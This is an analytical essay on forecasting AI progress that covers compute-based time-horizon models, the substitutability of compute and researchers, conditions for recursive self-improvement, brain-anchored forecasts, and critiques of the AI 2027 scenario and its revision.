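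### From compute to the time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues built the proportional model. Call the compute used to train a model C and the efficiency of its software A, so that effective compute is A × C. They assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute:

time horizon = F(A × C).

The function F can be any smooth curve. Whatever its shape, a 1% rise in A does as much as a 1% rise in C, so

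growth of horizon = s × (growth of C + growth of A),

where s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Growth here means growth of the logarithm, so halving it turns a fourfold yearly increase into a twofold one.

The next step is to explain what makes software improve. Whitfill and colleagues use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of ideas:

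dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

E is the compute spent on experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder further improvements become as the software gets better. Dividing both sides by A gives

growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β.

If software improves very quickly, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows down. If it improves slowly, the opposite happens. Growth therefore settles at the rate where the two keep pace with each other:

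growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

With compute growing as fast as it has been, this adjustment takes only months. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of research compute, both grow as fast as the total, and

growth of horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute.

The 1 stands for larger training runs and λ/β for better software. If s and λ/β stay constant, halving the growth of research compute halves the growth of the horizon.

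Whitfill and colleagues measured s at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. These values give an exponent of 0.45 × (1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.9, so if research compute grows 3.5-fold a year, the horizon roughly triples each year. That is close to METR's original trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If s is constant, models that share software should fall on a straight line when the logarithm of the horizon is plotted against the logarithm of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families that come in several sizes. They inferred most of the horizons from ordinary benchmark scores, but they also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

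They had 30 data points and gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. A single slope then explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The largest models fell a little below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest one short of data. To correct for this, the researchers used the Chinchilla formula to find the least compute that could have reached each model's loss, which raised the R² to 0.949. The slope implies that ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8 if the software stays the same.

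This is reasonable evidence for the first half of the model, although it comes from two model families that are now old. It doesn't test the second half, that experiments are what improves software, because software doesn't change within a family.

The points also still bend slightly. A curve that flattens at high compute fits better than a straight line, with an R² of 0.972.

### What a slowdown would do

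Forecasting with the model doesn't require separate values for s, λ and β, only their combined effect in the past:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that AI agents will then reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute keeps growing at its old rate. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown. If the relationship does flatten at high compute, even one-week tasks are delayed by seven years, compared with two in the main forecast.

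A simpler example shows how the arithmetic works. Suppose that the best horizon is 16 hours and the target is a working month of 167 hours. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4.

*METR Time Horizons* uses a doubling time of 3.5 months, or about 105 days. At that pace, the 3.4 doublings needed to reach a time horizon of one working month take about 355 days. If the growth of research compute halves at the outset, each doubling takes 210 days, and reaching that horizon takes about 710 days, almost two years. When Whitfill and colleagues include research staff as a second input, halving compute growth cuts the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, and reaching one working month takes about 21 months.

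The starting figure is the weakest part of this example, because sixteen hours was only the longest horizon METR could measure reliably in May 2026. If horizons have doubled every 105 days since then, two of the 3.4 doublings were complete by early December.

The measurements below that limit are also very rough. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). That interval spans 3.7 doublings, more than the whole distance in the example. So even someone who knew the doubling time exactly could be wrong by a year about when agents will manage a month of work.

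Horizons have already grown faster than the trend behind the 2029 date. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and doubling every seven months would have taken the frontier to 12 hours around the end of 2026. METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart at about 12 hours in February. Even five hours, the low end of the interval for that estimate, would have been slightly ahead of the trend. The forecast that a slowdown causes delays is untested because the slowdown hasn't happened.

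### Faster progress without faster compute growth

According to The Indian Express, METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up 1.9-fold without faster growth in training compute, which is a harder test of the model.

In the model, with λ/β at 0.95, larger training runs contribute 51% of progress and better software 49%. If the total rises from 1 to 1.9 while the contribution from training runs stays at 0.51, the software contribution has to rise from 0.49 to 1.39, almost threefold. According to the model, the compute for experiments must also have grown almost three times as fast. If it had been growing fourfold a year, it would have had to speed up to about 50-fold a year. Anthropic's research spending grew about fivefold in a year by Tom's Hardware's estimate, which is too little to pay for that increase.

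The finding therefore casts doubt on the assumption that only compute for experiments limits software progress. If AI agents can do research work, a company can add labour much faster than it can hire people, and software can improve faster than the compute for experiments grows. Whitfill and colleagues wrote that their model would become inaccurate once human or AI labour began to matter in this way.

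The earlier speed-up, in 2024, casts doubt on a different premise, that the horizon grows at a constant rate. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that two years of 3.5-month doublings leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have, equivalent to two extra years of ordinary progress. Compute costs didn't rise any faster than before. The model allows for a single large improvement, such as reinforcement learning, where A jumps once and growth then returns to the rate that compute supports, but there is no sign of that return yet.

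Neither result shows that compute has stopped mattering. If compute growth halved, training runs would grow more slowly however good the agents were. But a forecaster who cut predicted progress in the same proportion would probably overestimate the slowdown, by an amount that depends on how well labour can replace compute.

### Can researchers replace compute?

Economists measure how easily compute and researchers can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs uses σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, the two inputs can largely replace each other. When it is near 0, they work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries.

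Suppose a lab gets 100 times as many researchers but no more compute, and the two inputs have equal weight in the standard formula. Its effective research effort rises about 35-fold if σ is 2.6, about twofold if σ is 0.5, and not at all if σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their first version, they measured research compute in plain operations and got a σ of 2.58. In their second, they counted how many experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models and got −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

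The two answers differ because one uses the price of a single operation and the other uses the price of an experiment near the size of a frontier model. Operations became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, and labs shifted their spending towards compute, as they would if compute could replace researchers. But frontier models grew so fast that experiments near their size became more expensive relative to salaries. Labs spent more on these experiments anyway, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

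Which estimate is right depends on how much a lab can learn from small experiments, which can't be determined from the data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The second estimate could be badly wrong if that fraction changed over time, though its exact size doesn't matter. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the salaries come from job adverts and similar sources.

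The choice between the two versions matters a lot for whether a "software-only intelligence explosion" could happen, in which AI systems improve their own software ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, this is possible as long as good ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of compute eventually limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require each improvement to make the next one so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could have started it alone. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

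### When AI improves AI

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Fully automating AI research wouldn't guarantee it, because progress could still slow as ideas became harder to find.

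Their condition multiplies three numbers:

(growth of software ÷ growth of research inputs) × r × 6.5 > 1.

The first is the return on research, which is set to 1 because software efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The second, r, is the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point. The third is the number of ECI points gained when effective compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), which is 6.5. The condition therefore holds if r is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the condition to hold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive.

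To estimate the actual value of r, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out 16 points lower, in February 2025. Evidence at that time didn't clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% per point, well below the threshold. The staff's figure is probably too high, which would make the true value lower still. But r also seems to be rising, so an average over 16 points may understate its current value.

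The comparison is very uncertain because the 15% threshold depends on the rate of software progress. If software improves tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, and research inputs triple, the return on research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research inputs may have grown more than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

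Forecasters can also estimate r from company budgets. If labs spend efficiently, r equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI agents, multiplied by a number for how much one ECI point improves each agent. Cunningham and colleagues put that number at 0.15 to 0.3, based on research from 2023. Even at the higher value, a lab would have to spend about half its research budget on running agents to reach the 15% threshold. No lab publishes this share, though it would be one of the most useful spending figures for forecasters.

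Direct evidence of how much research speeds up as models improve is only beginning to appear. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. At 15% per point, that would correspond to a gap of about four ECI points between the models. The pilot tested only one task, and its result is easy for a computer to check, which suits AI, so the gain across all of a lab's research is probably smaller.

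Kwa (2026) instead bases his estimate on code output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if each line is worth as much as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Over the same 16 points, a twofold gain is about 4% per point, and even an eightfold gain is 14%.

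Acceleration could also begin and then stop. If agents improve only one part of the training process, the other parts soon account for most of the cost. Some parts can also improve only so far, since a program that already uses half of a chip's speed can at most double its efficiency. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that software progress may also stall unless training runs keep growing.

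However, money can strengthen the loop, because better models help pay for more compute and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that these financial loops add to the software loop, so progress could accelerate even if AI's direct contribution to research is below the threshold. They haven't yet estimated how strong the financial loops are. Their paper treats the financial loops as slower than the software loop, which is true of building a new data centre but less true of renting chips.

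### Forecasts anchored to the brain

The oldest forecasts based on inputs compare computers with the human brain. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec estimated how many operations the brain performs per second and predicted in 1988 that machines would match human intelligence in 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar methods around 2000 and predicted the late 2020s.

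In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a system like the brain, which is far more than it takes to run one. She then projected when better software and more compute would make that training possible. Her median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, was 2050. Tom Davidson's later model used the same anchor but added the effect of AI doing more and more of the research. With the settings he chose, the model gave a date of 2040.

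It's too early to judge either date, but the inputs can be checked. Compute and software have improved faster than Davidson expected, and with updated figures his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a related model from Epoch AI, gives 2034. Davidson's forecast moved by about ten years when its inputs were updated, so the original date wasn't much use, though the model may still be right about how the inputs combine.

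*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the record of this approach as surprisingly good. That description is generous, because Moravec's first date was wrong, and the forecasts by Kurzweil and Legg look good partly because many people now expect AGI around the dates they gave. Nobody knows how much compute AGI needs, and the brain is a poor guide because a network trained on text learns very differently.

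### AI 2027 and its revision

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. Its forecasting model extrapolated METR's time horizons instead of relying on comparisons with the brain. Individual forecasters gave median dates of 2027 or 2028 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI company's coding far faster and more cheaply than its engineers.

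Critics objected most strongly to one of the model's curves, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. When one reader changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The forecasters also gave no uncertainty range for the 10%.

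Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted part of this criticism. He added uncertainty to the 10% in an updated version and agreed to drop one argument for the curve, but he disagreed with the critics about method. The group still defends curves that reach infinity, arguing that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length. That is a fair reason to expect such a curve at some point, but it doesn't support a particular date. METR found that a plain exponential fitted horizons up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity.

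The group's revised model, published in December 2025, includes possible slowdowns in compute and labour. It also represents "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. Its median date for full automation of coding was about three to five years later than before. For his own forecast, Lifland moved the median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. He gave a 10% chance of a date before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of one after 2085.

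Most of the delay came from changes to the model, not from new data. In particular, the group lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. METR's later findings at Anthropic are evidence against that lower estimate, because AI assistance already speeds up research that people still direct.

Actual progress has also gone from appearing slower than *AI 2027* to appearing faster. In August 2025, readers of tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, noted that the scenario required a score of 85% on the SWE-bench coding test by the end of the month. The best score was about 75%, up from 64% when the scenario came out, so progress had been about half as fast as required. In November 2026, thezvi judged from METR's findings at Anthropic that AI research was several months ahead of the scenario. Neither comparison is a good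 test of the whole forecast, because the first used a single benchmark and the second a single company.

Forecasters who didn't rely on these models were more cautious. In a METR survey from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, gave 8%. Anthropic's doubled pace is still short of tripling, and other companies may not match it, but 2029 is more than two years away.
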